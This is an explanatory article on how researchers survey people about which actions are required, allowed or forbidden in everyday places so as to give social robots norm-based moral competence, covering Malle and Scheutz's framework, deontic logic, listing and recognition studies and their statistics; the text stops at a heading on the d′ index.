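# Asking people which actions are required, allowed and forbidden in order to design moral competence in robots

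## What moral competence in a robot means, and why people are asked about it

Moral competence in a robot is the ability to follow the social and moral norms of the people around it, notice when someone breaks them, and talk about the norms and the violations. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz, who directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University, have developed the idea since 2014, when they began a joint project with Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. As part of this work, they show ordinary people an everyday place and ask what a person is supposed to do, allowed to do, or not allowed to do there. They use the answers to develop the robot's rules.

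A hospital example shows why designers might ask people which actions are required, allowed and forbidden. A supervising nurse at the front desk tells a nurse-assistant robot to take Ms. Jones's medication to her room. Care robots already make deliveries, according to Olson (2025) in *A Formal Theory of Norms*. The door to the room is open, and the quickest plan is to roll straight in. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, consider this a mistake because the robot ought to announce itself first. Inside the room it should be quiet unless the patient asks a question, which it should answer. If the delivery includes pain medication, the robot may need the chief physician's permission to collect it. None of these rules follow from the task of moving a package from a desk to a bed, so they have to come from somewhere else. The stakes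 can also be much higher. Malle (2015), in *Integrating robot ethics and machine morality*, imagines a cancer patient who begs a robot nurse for more morphine while the supervising doctor is out of reach.

### The five elements

Malle told Stacey (2014), in an interview for Brown University, that most people take moral competence to mean "doing the right thing", but that a morally competent person needs several other capacities as well. *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014), the first published version of this account, had four components. *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015) split off vocabulary as a fifth and reordered the list to put prerequisites first.

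The foundation of moral competence is a system of norms, which includes concrete rules (don't eat with your fingers), broader principles (be polite to the elderly) and abstract values such as respect. The setting determines which norms apply and which take priority. The next component is a moral vocabulary, with words for norms ("fair", "obligation"), for violations and the people who commit them ("reckless", "thief"), and for responses to violations ("blame", "forgiveness").

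The third element, moral cognition and affect, is the ability to spot a violation and judge the person who committed it. Malle and Scheutz give the example of Sharon, who takes a T-shirt out of a store without paying. About 75 percent of people judge that she did it intentionally. Learning that she was homeless and needed a shirt should remove their remaining doubt. If they learn instead that she forgot to take it off before leaving the fitting room, they will see it as an accident. A robot with this ability would blame her differently in the two cases, as people would. It is less clear whether the robot must also feel anything. Malle and Scheutz find no compelling evidence that moral judgment requires emotion, but they expect people to be upset by a robot that coldly states how much blame a man deserves for hitting a child.

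Moral decision and action means including norms in one's own plans, which is harder than noticing when other people violate them. Young children, for example, can detect many violations but still have trouble restraining themselves. Moral communication, the last element, covers criticizing others and explaining one's own behavior. To explain a violation, the robot has to know whether it acted on purpose, because it needs to give reasons that justify an intentional violation or causes that excuse an accidental one.

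Norms supply the standard on which the other four elements depend. A choice of action becomes a moral choice when norms guide and constrain it, a judgment of blame presupposes that someone broke a norm, and an apology makes no sense without a norm. Malle and Scheutz's later account, *Learning How to Behave*, makes this dependence easier to see by regrouping the same elements into two constituents (norms and vocabulary) and three activities (judgment, action and communication). Since the other elements rely on norms, a designer has to put the norms in place first, whatever else the robot is meant to do.

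This framework does not require deciding whether a robot could be a moral agent, the question that dominated earlier writing on machine morality. Scholars have proposed embodiment, consciousness, a soul and free will as criteria for agency, but Malle objects that many of these raise more questions than they answer. Competence, by contrast, can come in parts and in degrees, as it does in children. A robot might detect violations well but be unable to discuss them, and a security robot may need a different mix of abilities from a care robot. Malle and Scheutz list what ordinary people expect of one another, and do not claim to have found what "true" moral competence is. They assume that people will expect at least some of the same things from social robots, so public expectations are part of the framework before anyone runs a survey.

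This move still leaves a role for agency. Malle and Scheutz predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent, with some rights and obligations and as a target of blame, once they perceive that it has norms and at least one of the other elements. In *Robot Morality* (2017), Schmiljun argues that the components are inconsistent and rely so heavily on our common understanding of personhood that they reopen the question of whether machines can be people. That objection seems most serious for blame and apology, and weaker for norms, the bottom element, since a robot can hold and follow the rule about announcing itself at a patient's door whether or not it is a person.

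### What counts as a norm

Since 2019, Malle and his colleagues have used a working definition of a norm, with small changes, as an instruction in a given community to do, or not do, an action in a given context, which enough members in fact follow and demand of each other. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) call the first condition prevalence and the second normative demand. They deliberately leave punishment out of the definition because a community might uphold a norm so reliably that nobody ever has to enforce it. The account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) is similar but gives a larger role to social sanctions and pressure, which on this account typically keep people complying.

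The formal version in Malle and colleagues packs the definition into a tuple:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D is the deontic operator, which marks the action as required, allowed or forbidden. Its subscript f is the norm's strength, or how insistently people demand compliance. P is prevalence, the extent to which the community actually complies. For the robot at the door, S would be the hospital's staff and patients, C "in a patient's room, delivering medication", A "announce yourself" and D a prescription. To use invented numbers, f might be 0.8 and P 0.9, meaning that people insist on the action fairly strongly and do it nine times in ten. If the robot is unsure of either value, it can hold an interval instead of a single number.

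f and P are best kept apart. The 2019 paper points out that strong demand for a norm sometimes lingers after compliance has declined, and everybody in such a community may know how strong the norm is. Folding prevalence into the uncertainty around a norm's strength, a proposal the paper also mentions, would make a widely ignored norm look like a vague one. Malle and colleagues define prevalence as the share of people who comply, yet the "prevalence rates" they report, from 94 down to 21 percent, come from what people stated in a survey. The share of respondents who name a norm is evidence about shared knowledge of it, but does not measure how many of them obey it.

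The demand condition separates norms from preferences and habits. Malle and colleagues use the example of milk in coffee. Many people take it, but nobody insists that others do the same, so it is only a common preference. Getting in line to order the coffee is a norm. A robot that confused the two might put milk in every cup or reproach people who drink their coffee black. Some evidence suggests that people distinguish norms from preferences when researchers question them. *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) summarizes a follow-up study in which some participants typed what they would want to do in a pictured scene. Their answers overlapped with the prescriptions that others gave but were clearly distinguishable from them.

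Norms differ from values in being tied to a context. People can serve ideals such as fairness, dignity and loyalty through many different actions in many places, whereas a norm specifies an action for a particular setting. For example, "announce yourself before you go in" is one norm that might express the value of respect for patients. A change of setting can reverse the judgment of an action. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, hitting someone may be fine, even expected, in a boxing match.

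### Required, allowed and forbidden

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duties and permissions, has a small textbook core. Write O(p) for "it is obligatory that p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) then builds the other notions from that one:

- p is permissible if its opposite is not obligatory: ¬O(¬p)
- p is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory: O(¬p)
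- p is optional if neither p nor its opposite is obligatory: ¬O(p) and ¬O(¬p)

By definition, "forbidden" means "not permissible", so "you are not allowed to do this here" and "you are forbidden to do this here" should apply to the same actions, even if readers respond to the two wordings differently.

To say that everything required is also allowed, we have to assume that nobody ever has both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it (if O(p), then ¬O(¬p)). Textbook systems adopt this as an axiom, but the rules given to a hospital robot may violate it. A robot with one rule to be quiet in a patient's room and another to answer the patient's questions has two incompatible duties when the patient asks one. Malle and colleagues would treat many such conflicts as a sign that the context is defined too coarsely, and would write a separate rule for "in the room, and the patient has asked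 something". In the conflicts that remain, they let the stronger norm prevail.

"Allowed" is ambiguous. In logic, permissible actions include obligatory ones, but in conversation, "you're allowed to" often suggests that you may also choose not to. Malle and colleagues accept the logical definition, but they found that 37.5 percent of the 80 most common prescriptions across eight scenes were not among the most common permissions for the same scenes. This suggests that "allowed to" brings other actions to mind, perhaps optional ones. It doesn't refute the logical definition, because different people answered the two questions, and leaving an action off a list is not the same as denying that it is allowed.

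Many of these researchers favor a scale that runs from −1 for the strongest prohibitions through 0 for permissions to +1 for the strongest prescriptions. This scale fits the narrower sense of permission, in which an action is allowed but not required. The 2019 paper uses 0, 0.5 and 1 for the same three points. Permissions don't quite fit the definition of a norm, because a permission does not instruct anyone to do or refrain from anything. The 2021 paper therefore names prescriptions and prohibitions as the two major types of norm, though the study also included questions about permissions.

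The scale adds degree to the textbook operators. Talking on the phone on a train is less strongly prohibited than pushing another passenger to the ground, but a single operator for "forbidden" does not capture the difference. Malle (2020), in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, ran four studies on the language of norms and found that English speakers largely agree on how to rank its terms by strength. "Frowned upon" is weaker than "unacceptable", which is weaker than "forbidden". Among terms for what people should do, "called for" is weaker than "expected", which is weaker than "required". A robot with access to these grades has some basis for deciding which rule to break when it cannot keep them all.

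### Where the rules could come from

A robot's rules could come from an ethical theory, from its designers or from the community it will work in. A theory offers principled grounds, but somebody has to choose the theory, and Malle counts that choice among the harder problems in the field. A general principle about welfare or duty is also hard to turn into a specific instruction, such as to speak up at an open door. Designers can write that instruction directly, but they may never have worked on a ward, and they would struggle to cover every situation. The obstacles Malle lists to preprogramming a full network of norms include the number of norms, their dependence on context, the adjustments each conflict requires, and new tasks for which nobody has written a rule.

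If a norm exists only where people demand it of each other and follow it, then those people are the best available source on what it is. They are also the people who will be around the robot. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* explains that shared norms make people far more predictable to one another, and the same should hold for a robot that follows them. Malle and colleagues give good reasons not to rely on robots learning norms by watching people. When people comply with a prohibition, there is usually nothing to observe. Common behavior also isn't always a norm. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line is a norm.

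Asking people makes the community an authority on what its norms are, but not on whether they are right. It also leaves open whether some principles should bind every robot everywhere, and no survey will cover every situation. In 2015 Malle called preprogramming a whole norm network pointless and preferred robots that people would raise much as they raise children. But by 2019 he, Bello and Scheutz judged that a hybrid was safest, with some norms built in at the start and the rest learned. For the nurse assistant, Malle and colleagues would supplement the surveys with nursing textbooks, hospital manuals and interviews with the people concerned. They call the result a Starting Norm Base and expect the robot's users to correct it.

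## Choosing the situations, the respondents and the questions

Malle and colleagues recommend deciding on the robot's community and role before choosing the situations. For a robot nurse assistant, they would start with a dozen or so broad contexts, such as the break room, the hallway and the patient's room. They would later split these into variants, since entering a room where the patient is alone differs from entering while a doctor is there. But they didn't design their own listing studies for a particular robot. They wanted to know how people hold norms in mind, so they picked places that almost anyone would recognize.

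### Eight public places

For their 2021 paper, Malle and colleagues began with 40 physical settings typical of modern life, including a classroom, an elevator and a restaurant. They classified each one as public or private, as a place of work or recreation, and as natural or human-made. They dropped the private settings and chose equal numbers of settings from the four combinations of the other two distinctions. They also wanted scenes that most people would know, that differed clearly from each other, and that were easy to show in a picture.

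One set of pictures showed a vegetable harvest, a jogging path, a restaurant and a public restroom, and the other showed a cave, a beach, a boardroom and a library. Each respondent saw only one set, so the researchers could check whether a result held for both. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) give another reason for the split in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*. Earlier participants had tended to describe the pictures in the first set as activities and those in the second as locations. This difference had no effect on the results.

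Malle and colleagues left out private settings because public ones are most likely to bring out norms that people share. That makes sense for a first study, but their agreement figures therefore come from settings where people are most likely to agree. Many social robots will work in homes, where the relevant community may be a single family. *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark for robot planners, includes several household norms among its eleven types of task, such as turning off faucets, washing used dishes and staying out of private rooms. Its scenes start from norms the researchers had already chosen, which is a reasonable way to test whether a robot complies but can't uncover norms the team hadn't thought of.

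The contrast between the eight scenes also matters. A cave and a boardroom have little in common, so it is not very surprising that people list different norms for them. Eight restaurants would presumably share many more norms. Malle and colleagues raise this limitation, though they state the effect in reverse, apparently by mistake. They also concede that dangerous places might bring more prohibitions to mind than these mostly calm ones did.

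### Pictures or descriptions

A picture shows a place without the researcher having to describe it. Any written description selects some details, and a phrase like "a quiet library" reveals the norm. *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2023) makes a related argument for images, that in real life people see their context and rarely have it described to them.

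Pictures, however, can leave it unclear what is physically possible. Han and colleagues paired about 2,200 images with actions and asked five people per pair whether the action was wrong, okay or physically impossible. The annotators disagreed on about half of the pairs. Han and colleagues attribute this to culture and differing perspectives, but in 727 of the 1,049 pairs where the answers split two ways, one of the two answers was "impossible". Much of the disagreement was therefore about what someone could do in the scene, and not only about what they should do. The disagreement rate is also a poor guide to how often people disagree about everyday situations, because a language model devised these situations to make ordinary actions wrong.

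Words are better than pictures for facts that a camera can't record, such as how urgent a delivery is, and they let a researcher change one fact and keep the rest the same. A still picture also leaves out what happened a moment earlier. *EgoNormia* (2025), a test of how well AI models understand norms, uses first-person video instead. Malle and colleagues plan to use virtual reality for later rounds of robot training because, they argue, text misses much of the spatial detail that helps people recognize a context. Their listing studies used only pictures, so we can't tell how many answers would have changed if people had read about a library instead of seeing one.

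### Who the respondent is in the scene

A restaurant has one set of norms for waiters and another for customers. If respondents could choose their own role, the researchers would get a mixture of both sets and might mistake it for disagreement. So each trial in the 2021 study opened with a sentence that assigned a role, such as "You are a farm worker doing this". The sentence stayed on the screen for two seconds before the picture appeared, and then the question appeared below the picture.

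*NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 155,000 norms tied to particular situations, shows how much can depend on a person's role. Drinking coffee in a café is normal for a customer but not for a barista at work. Malle and colleagues point out that a robot learning by observing a classroom, without any notion of roles, would conclude that the teacher keeps breaking the rules.

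Malle and colleagues list the place, the time, the kind of event and who else is present as parts of a context, along with the role. The picture and the opening sentence specify the place and the role, but respondents have to imagine much of the rest. If one person imagines the restaurant at noon and another imagines it at closing time, they may give different answers even if they agree about every norm.

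### Whose norms

Respondents in the 2021 study came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. The analysis covered 119 people with an average age of just under 35, of whom 82 percent were white and 42 percent female. Each person answered one type of question about one set of scenes, so each list comes from the answers of about 20 people. A follow-up study had 120 people for each type of norm.

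A sample like this can give a rough idea of what Americans expect of each other in a library or on a beach, because nearly all of the respondents have been to one. It is much weaker evidence about a vegetable harvest. Few of the respondents are likely to have worked on a farm, so they have to imagine the job described in the role sentence, and their answers give an outsider's idea of its norms. By Malle's definition, a norm belongs to the people who demand it of each other, which means farm workers for the harvest and the hospital's staff and patients for the nurse assistant.

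Respondents from outside a culture can miss its norms. Ziems and colleagues recruited annotators in the United States, and one of them, who probably knew the custom, marked honoring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year. Another, who did not know it, marked the same behavior as unexpected. A designer who kept only the norms that most annotators recognized could leave a well-established custom out of the robot's rules.

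Others outside this line of research have also called for consulting the people whom robots will serve. Dosso, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Designing user centered policy for social robotics*, consulted the aging and dementia community because policies on social robots lacked the views of the people who use them. The World Economic Forum (2026), in *How can we design social robots*, asks designers to reflect the norms of the communities their robots serve. Neither source settles who counts as part of the community. Nurses, patients and visiting relatives may want different things from a robot in the same hallway, and a survey that pools their answers will favor the largest group.

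### The wording of the question

The 2021 study used one exact question, or probe, for each type of norm. Malle and colleagues tried other wordings in the follow-up and in a recognition task, where people answered yes or no about actions the researchers supplied.

| Type of norm | Probe in the 2021 listing task | Other wordings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription | What are you supposed to do here? | should, obligated, required |
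| Permission | What are you allowed to do here? | permitted |
| Prohibition | What are you not allowed to do here? | forbidden |

Each person answered the same probe for all four scenes. This probably kept the lists cleaner, since someone asked for both prescriptions and prohibitions might type "be quiet" for the first and then simply reverse it to "shouting" for the second. However, it also means that a person's prescriptions can't be compared with that same person's permissions.

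After a practice trial, respondents had up to 60 seconds per scene to type as many answers as they could, pressing Enter after each one. Two thirds of the answers arrived in the first 30 seconds, and the follow-up cut the limit to 30. A short limit suits researchers who want to know which norms a place brings to mind quickly, but a hospital that wants a thorough list has less reason to hurry people.

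The prohibition probe used the phrase "not allowed", and people may take longer to process negations, which could have made prohibitions look harder to think of than they are. The follow-up therefore used "forbidden" instead, and prohibitions still differed from prescriptions in the same ways. The three alternative probes for prescriptions also produced consistent patterns. The choice of wording still matters to a designer, because "forbidden" is at the strong end of Malle's ranking of terms, and someone asked only for forbidden actions may leave out those that are merely frowned upon. Malle and colleagues suggest using such graded terms as probes to collect norms of a particular strength.

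Two control questions tested whether the task draws out norms. The first asked what people would want to do, and the answers differed from the prescriptions. The second asked what comes to mind, and those answers differed much more. In the restaurant scene, only one of the ten most common prescriptions matched any of the ten most common associations. Malle and colleagues conclude that the listing task draws out norms rather than whatever people associate with the picture.

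The evidence for this is good but incomplete. People who are asked what comes to mind in a restaurant can name objects, such as tables or menus, while the norm probes ask for actions, so the form of the question may explain part of the gap. Neither control asked what people usually do there. This seems the more serious problem, because Malle's definition separates norms from common habits, and some of the answers look much like habits. In Sarathy and colleagues' data, for example, people most often listed reading and studying as allowed in a library. Ziems and colleagues deliberately combine norms and habits in their label "expected", which covers behavior that duty requires as well as behavior that is merely very likely. A robot that relied on this label could not distinguish a duty, such as standing in line for coffee, from a habit, such as putting milk in it.

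### Listing, ranking and dilemmas

Open-ended listing comes from research on how people categorize scenes. In 1983 the psychologists Barbara Tversky and Kathleen Hemenway asked participants to list activities that were "appropriate" in various scenes, and took the answers as evidence about scene categories. Malle and colleagues think the same answers also reveal norms. They kept the listing format but asked a separate question for each type of norm, since "appropriate" might mean required, allowed or usual.

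A listing task has the advantage that respondents supply the actions, including some the designer would never have thought of, but it collects only what respondents happen to think of. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes evidence that people tend not to consider options that violate a norm, and may have no opinion about an option they have never considered. An action might therefore be missing from a list of prohibitions because it is so bad that nobody thought of it. If half of the respondents mention a norm, listing also can't show whether the other half reject it or just didn't think of it. Panizza, Dimant and colleagues, in *Measuring Norm Pluralism and Tolerance*, developed a task to detect several competing norms in one situation, though they tested it on economic games and not on everyday places.

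Ranking allows precise comparisons but rules out open-ended answers. The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank that seeks public input on robot design, tried it in a small pilot that the roboticist AJung Moon describes in Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014). A robot delivering mail needs an elevator that it can't share with another person. The scenario had twelve versions, which varied whether the person was waiting for the elevator or already inside, whether they were empty-handed, carrying heavy things or in a wheelchair, and whether the mail was urgent. For each one, eight people ranked four responses by how appropriate they were. The robot could let the person go first, stand there and do nothing, insist on taking the elevator, or explain its errand and ask whether the person was in a hurry.

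When the mail was urgent, respondents ranked explaining and asking highest and doing nothing lowest. When it was not, they preferred letting the person go first and ranked insisting lowest. Neither the wheelchair nor the person's position changed the top or bottom choice. This would have been hard to discover by listing, because showing which facts matter requires a controlled comparison. The rankings were also easy to use. A learning algorithm received its largest reward for choosing the top-ranked response and its largest penalty for choosing the bottom-ranked one. The team then programmed a PR2, a large research robot, to act on the top-ranked responses. According to the Open Roboethics initiative's *If a robot can’t share the elevator, should it yield?*, this puts the moral and social norms of the people concerned into the design process.

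"Norms" may be too strong a word for what the survey measured. Moon also describes the data as people's preferences, and a ranking can't distinguish the two. The top response might be a duty or just the most pleasant of four acceptable options, and the bottom one might be forbidden or just a bit rude. The result also depended on which options the team thought to include, such as asking whether the person was in a hurry, which ranked first. Eight people are enough to try out a method, but too few to establish how robots should behave in elevators.

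Some fixed-option surveys avoid the first of these problems by asking about each action separately. Dieter Vanderelst, a robotics researcher, designed a survey about care robots and health privacy that asks which of several robot actions are permissible, so respondents can accept all of them or none. *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) applies a similar idea while the robot is in use. In each new scene, a humanoid robot called Pepper asks its human partner which of the actions it can perform are obligatory, forbidden or permissible. Every answer is then about something the robot can do, but the robot never asks about actions it can't perform, even if people in that place would insist on them.

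Dilemmas have probably received the most public attention. Robohub's examples include a rescue robot that hears two faint voices in earthquake rubble, a child's and an older adult's, and has to choose which to follow. Cal State Fullerton invites the public to judge cases in which a robot's honesty conflicts with its loyalty. Such cases can show which of two norms people consider stronger, which a plain list of norms does not show. But whoever writes a dilemma must already know both norms, so a hospital could survey thousands of people about the patient who begs for morphine and still not learn that a robot should announce itself at the door.

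Free comments can recover some of what fixed choices lose. More than 320 people answered the Open Roboethics initiative's poll on whether a care robot should bring an alcoholic a drink. Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink?* reports that one of them advised the designers to let robots be wrong once in a while. This surprised the organizers, who had assumed that a robot should do the right thing as often as possible.

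Some situations fit none of these formats well. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, Arnold and Scheutz object that much research on people and robots covers only short, one-on-one encounters. They imagine a household robot playing a clapping game with a child, who makes a mistake and shoves the robot. A parent angrily yanks the child away. The robot notices the child's distress, puts a game on its chest screen and beckons the child to sit in its warm lap. Whether the robot is being kind or intruding between parent and child may depend on what the family is used to and how often this happens, and a photograph of the living room would show neither.

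## Collecting the lists, scoring them and checking them

The 119 respondents in the 2021 listing study typed about six answers for each scene, nearly 3,000 phrases in all. Before a robot can use these phrases, someone has to decide which ones name the same norm, count how many people gave each norm, and find out whether the people who didn't mention a norm would have agreed with it.

Malle, Scheutz and their colleagues described this work in papers from 2017, 2020 and 2021, which appear to report overlapping data. The scenes, the 60-second limit and most of the questions are the same, but the counts differ slightly. Sarathy and colleagues reported 100 people in the listing task in 2017. Malle and colleagues reported 80 in 2020, leaving out the permission question, and 119 in 2021, after dropping two people with duplicate IDs. The share of prohibitions that belonged to a single scene was 46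 percent in 2020 and 48.8 percent in 2021, while the figure for prescriptions was 87.5 percent in both years. It would therefore be a mistake to add the samples together or count the papers as three confirmations of one result. The 2021 figures are preferable for the listing task because that paper describes the sample and scoring most fully. The 2017 paper is still useful because it includes the permissions people listed for two of the scenes.

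### Merging answers that mean the same thing

People phrase the same norm in different ways, such as "be quiet", "be silent" and "don't talk". If each phrase counts separately, a norm that everybody knows can look like three norms that few people know. In the 2021 study, two coders gave a common label to answers for the same scene that had highly similar meanings. They kept apart answers that could refer to different norms, such as serving customers and delivering food in the restaurant. Malle and colleagues report the coders' agreement as "> .80%", presumably meaning more than 80 percent.

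Merging similar phrases can lose distinctions that matter for a robot. "Be quiet" and "don't talk" are close enough for most people, who make little noise in a library except by talking. But a robot with a loud motor could be noisy without talking. A design team would benefit from keeping the original phrases alongside the merged labels.

The scores also depend on how strictly coders merge answers. Sarathy and colleagues merged only answers that were identical in meaning, so "listening" and "listening to music" stayed separate. Their list for the jogging path has separate entries for running and jogging, which many people would consider the same activity. Broader merging raises agreement because more people then share each label. It probably also lowers context specificity, since a broad label such as "exercising" fits more places than a narrow one.

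### Scoring agreement and context specificity

Agreement is a simple proportion, which the researchers calculated separately for each scene and each type of norm:

agreement = people who listed the norm for the scene ÷ people who answered that question about the scene

Malle and colleagues ranked the norms in each scene by agreement and kept the top ten. Agreement on the top ten permissions averaged 38 percent, but it dropped quickly down the list. Agreement on the top five permissions and prescriptions ranged from 30 to 75 percent. By tenth place, according to the 2020 paper, agreement on prescriptions and prohibitions averaged between 15 and 20 percent. Each list came from about 20 people, so this amounts to three or four people, and one additional respondent could move a norm into or out of the top ten.

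Context specificity requires a comparison between scenes. Ten norms from each of eight scenes make 80 norms of each type, and Malle and colleagues counted how many of them appeared in only one scene's top ten:

context specificity = norms in only one scene's top ten ÷ 80

The result for permissions was 66 out of 80, or 82.5 percent. The result across all three types was 72.9 percent, and prohibitions were well below the other two.

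This measure depends heavily on the cutoff. If a norm ranks third in one scene and eleventh in another, it counts as unique to the first. A norm also counts as absent from a scene if it applies there but nobody mentions it. A high score is therefore good evidence that different places make people think of different actions, but weaker evidence that different rules hold there.

### The library and the jogging path

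Sarathy and colleagues published the seven most common permissions for the library and the jogging path, with the share of people who listed each one and its average position in their lists. They did not report how many people each set of percentages was based on, but all seven library percentages fit a group of 19 (16 out of 19 is 84 percent, for example), and all seven jogging percentages fit a group of 15. These inferred sizes are plausible, since dividing 100 people among three questions and two sets of scenes gives about 17 per group.

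The table adds the inferred head counts and a 95 percent interval for each share. The interval is roughly the range of values in the wider population that are compatible with the sample. The intervals use Wilson's formula, which suits small samples.

| Scene | Permitted action | Share who listed it | People (inferred) | 95% interval | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | reading | 84% | 16 of 19 | 62–94% | 2.1 |
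| Library | studying | 68% | 13 of 19 | 46–85% | 1.8 |
| Library | sitting | 47% | 9 of 19 | 27–68% | 3.1 |
| Library | checking out books | 47% | 9 of 19 | 27–68% | 4.4 |
| Library | using computers | 32% | 6 of 19 | 15–54% | 5.3 |
| Library | learning | 32% | 6 of 19 | 15–54% | 6.0 |
| Library | being quiet | 32% | 6 of 19 | 15–54% | 7.5 |
| Jogging path | walking | 87% | 13 of 15 | 62–96% | 1.4 |
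| Jogging path | running | 87% | 13 of 15 | 62–96% | 1.9 |
| Jogging path | jogging | 53% | 8 of 15 | 30–75% | 4.8 |
| Jogging path | talking | 53% | 8 of 15 | 30–75% | 5.1 |
| Jogging path | listening to music | 33% | 5 of 15 | 15–58% | 4.3 |
| Jogging path | biking | 27% | 4 of 15 | 11–52% | 4.7 |
| Jogging path | looking at birds | 27% | 4 of 15 | 11–52% | 6.2 |

The two lists have no action in common. The top seven permissions for each of the eight scenes made 56 in total, and only five of them appeared in more than one scene.

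The intervals are wide. Most people would clearly list reading for a library, but the share who would list using computers could be anywhere from one in seven to slightly more than half. The data can't show whether more people would list reading than studying, or whether a majority would list sitting. The latter matters if a designer plans to keep only the norms that at least half of the respondents mention. The intervals account only for chance, not for differences between the respondents and the community in question.

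Larger groups would give more precise estimates. Malle and colleagues had 120 people per type of norm in their follow-up. If they again used two sets of scenes, each list came from about 60 people, and the interval around 32 percent would shrink to roughly 22 to 45 percent. They summarized that study in a paragraph and did not publish its lists.

People tend to list widely shared norms early. If they typed their answers in random order, the average position would be 4.2 for the library and 4.6 for the jogging path. Reading, studying, walking and running all came much earlier. Talking is an exception, because about half of the group listed it for the jogging path, but typically in fifth place. In the 2021 data, the correlation between a norm's agreement and its position was −0.26 across the top tens of all three types, so differences in agreement account for only about 7 percent of the variation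 in position. A designer could treat an early position as a hint that a norm is central, but should not rank norms by it.

The late positions also need careful interpretation. Only people who typed at least seven answers could have put "being quiet" seventh, so its average position of 7.5 comes mostly from people who wrote long lists. It is also an odd permission, since being quiet in a library is usually a duty. Perhaps people thought of it only after they had run out of things they might want to do there.

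### Checking the lists with yes-or-no questions

If the inferred group size is right, 13 of the 19 people did not list using computers as something allowed in a library. They probably did not think it was forbidden. To check such cases, the researchers recruited 360 more people for the recognition task.

Each person saw four scenes and judged 14 actions per scene, one at a time and in random order. People in the permission group answered "Are you allowed to do this here?" or "Are you permitted to do this here?" by pressing a key for yes or no. They had no time limit and received no feedback. Seven of the 14 actions were local, meaning that they were among those people had listed most often for that scene. The other seven were nonlocal and came from the top sevens of other scenes. For the library, the nonlocal actions were:

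- eating (from the beach)
- walking (from the cave)
- listening (from the boardroom)
- filling boxes (from the vegetable harvest)
- washing hands (from the public restroom)
- running (from the jogging path)
- talking (from the restaurant)

The researchers left out nonlocal actions that would have been absurd in the new scene, such as checking out books in a public restroom. This made the test more demanding, because respondents couldn't reject nonlocal actions merely for being impossible or silly. The researchers also left out nonlocal actions that people might confuse with a local one.

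According to Sarathy and colleagues, people accepted local permissions 97.2 percent of the time and nonlocal ones 66.1 percent of the time. For both the library and the jogging path, they accepted 99 percent of the local actions, but they accepted only 43 percent of the nonlocal actions for the library and 75 percent for the jogging path. Using computers was one of the seven local actions for the library, so nearly everyone agreed that it was allowed, although only about a third of the earlier respondents had listed it.

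The listing task understates agreement because people have to think of a norm before they can report it. Most respondents stopped typing before their minute was up, presumably because nothing else came to mind. In 2020, Malle and colleagues described the listing figures as very conservative estimates of actual agreement.

Survey researchers know this effect from other subjects. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 US presidential election that asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was one of five listed options, 58 percent chose it, but only 35 percent of those who answered in their own words named it. The parallel is loose, since voters had to pick one issue and the listing task allowed any number of norms. A fixed list can also miss answers. In the same poll, 43 percent of those who answered in their own words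 named something outside the five options. Pew Research Center notes that researchers sometimes begin with open questions and turn the most common answers into options for a later survey, which is the order the listing and recognition tasks follow.

Yes-or-no questions can err in the other direction, because some people tend to say yes whatever the question is, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, measured it by randomly giving people either a political claim or its negation. On a high-quality survey panel, measured belief in the claims was about 5 percentage points higher among people given the claim than among people given its negation. On a lower-quality platform the difference was 10 to 15 points, and attention checks did not fully solve the problem.

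Malle's respondents came from Mechanical Turk, which Cruz and colleagues did not test in this study. Whether people may sit in a library is also easier to judge than whether a politician made a particular remark years ago, so the bias toward saying yes may well be smaller for everyday norms. Even a correction of 15 points would leave agreement on the local permissions above 80 percent, far higher than most of the listing figures. The 66.1 percent for nonlocal actions is harder to interpret, because some of those yeses may come from the bias but others are correct, since people are allowed to walk in a library.

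The researchers' exclusions also raise agreement a little. In the 2021 analysis, Malle and colleagues removed 17 of the 339 participants because they had said yes to five or fewer of their 28 local actions. These people had probably misunderstood the task or weren't cooperating, but removing people because they disagree always raises the measured agreement. If the 17 were spread evenly across the three types of norm, keeping them would have lowered the figure for local permissions from 98 percent to about 94 percent.

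A designer could check for acquiescence by asking half of the respondents whether an action is allowed and the other half whether it is forbidden. The existing data can't be used for this comparison because the people who answered the prohibition question judged a different set of actions. A designer could also ask "Is this allowed or forbidden here?", which people can't answer with a simple yes. Cruz and colleagues and Pew Research Center both prefer such explicit choices to asking people whether they agree with a statement.

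The recognition task also suggests that listing exaggerates how much norms differ between places. Hardly any permissions appeared in the top lists of two different scenes, yet people accepted about two thirds of the permissions taken from other scenes. Malle and colleagues draw the same conclusion in the 2021 paper and add that a norm listed for only one place may still apply in another, though more weakly. A robot can therefore infer very little about whether an action is allowed in the library from the fact that it is missing from the library list.

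Language models could provide a cheaper check on the lists. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared models with individual people at predicting how appropriate others would find everyday behaviors, and the models came closer to the average rating than nearly every individual did. A design team could have a model judge thousands of actions and then show people the ones where its answers conflict with the survey. But the average opinion of a large population is a poor guide to what the nurses on one ward expect. Models also represent some places badly, as the title of *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) states. They therefore seem better suited to finding gaps in a list than to replacing the people who supply it.

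### The discrimination index d′

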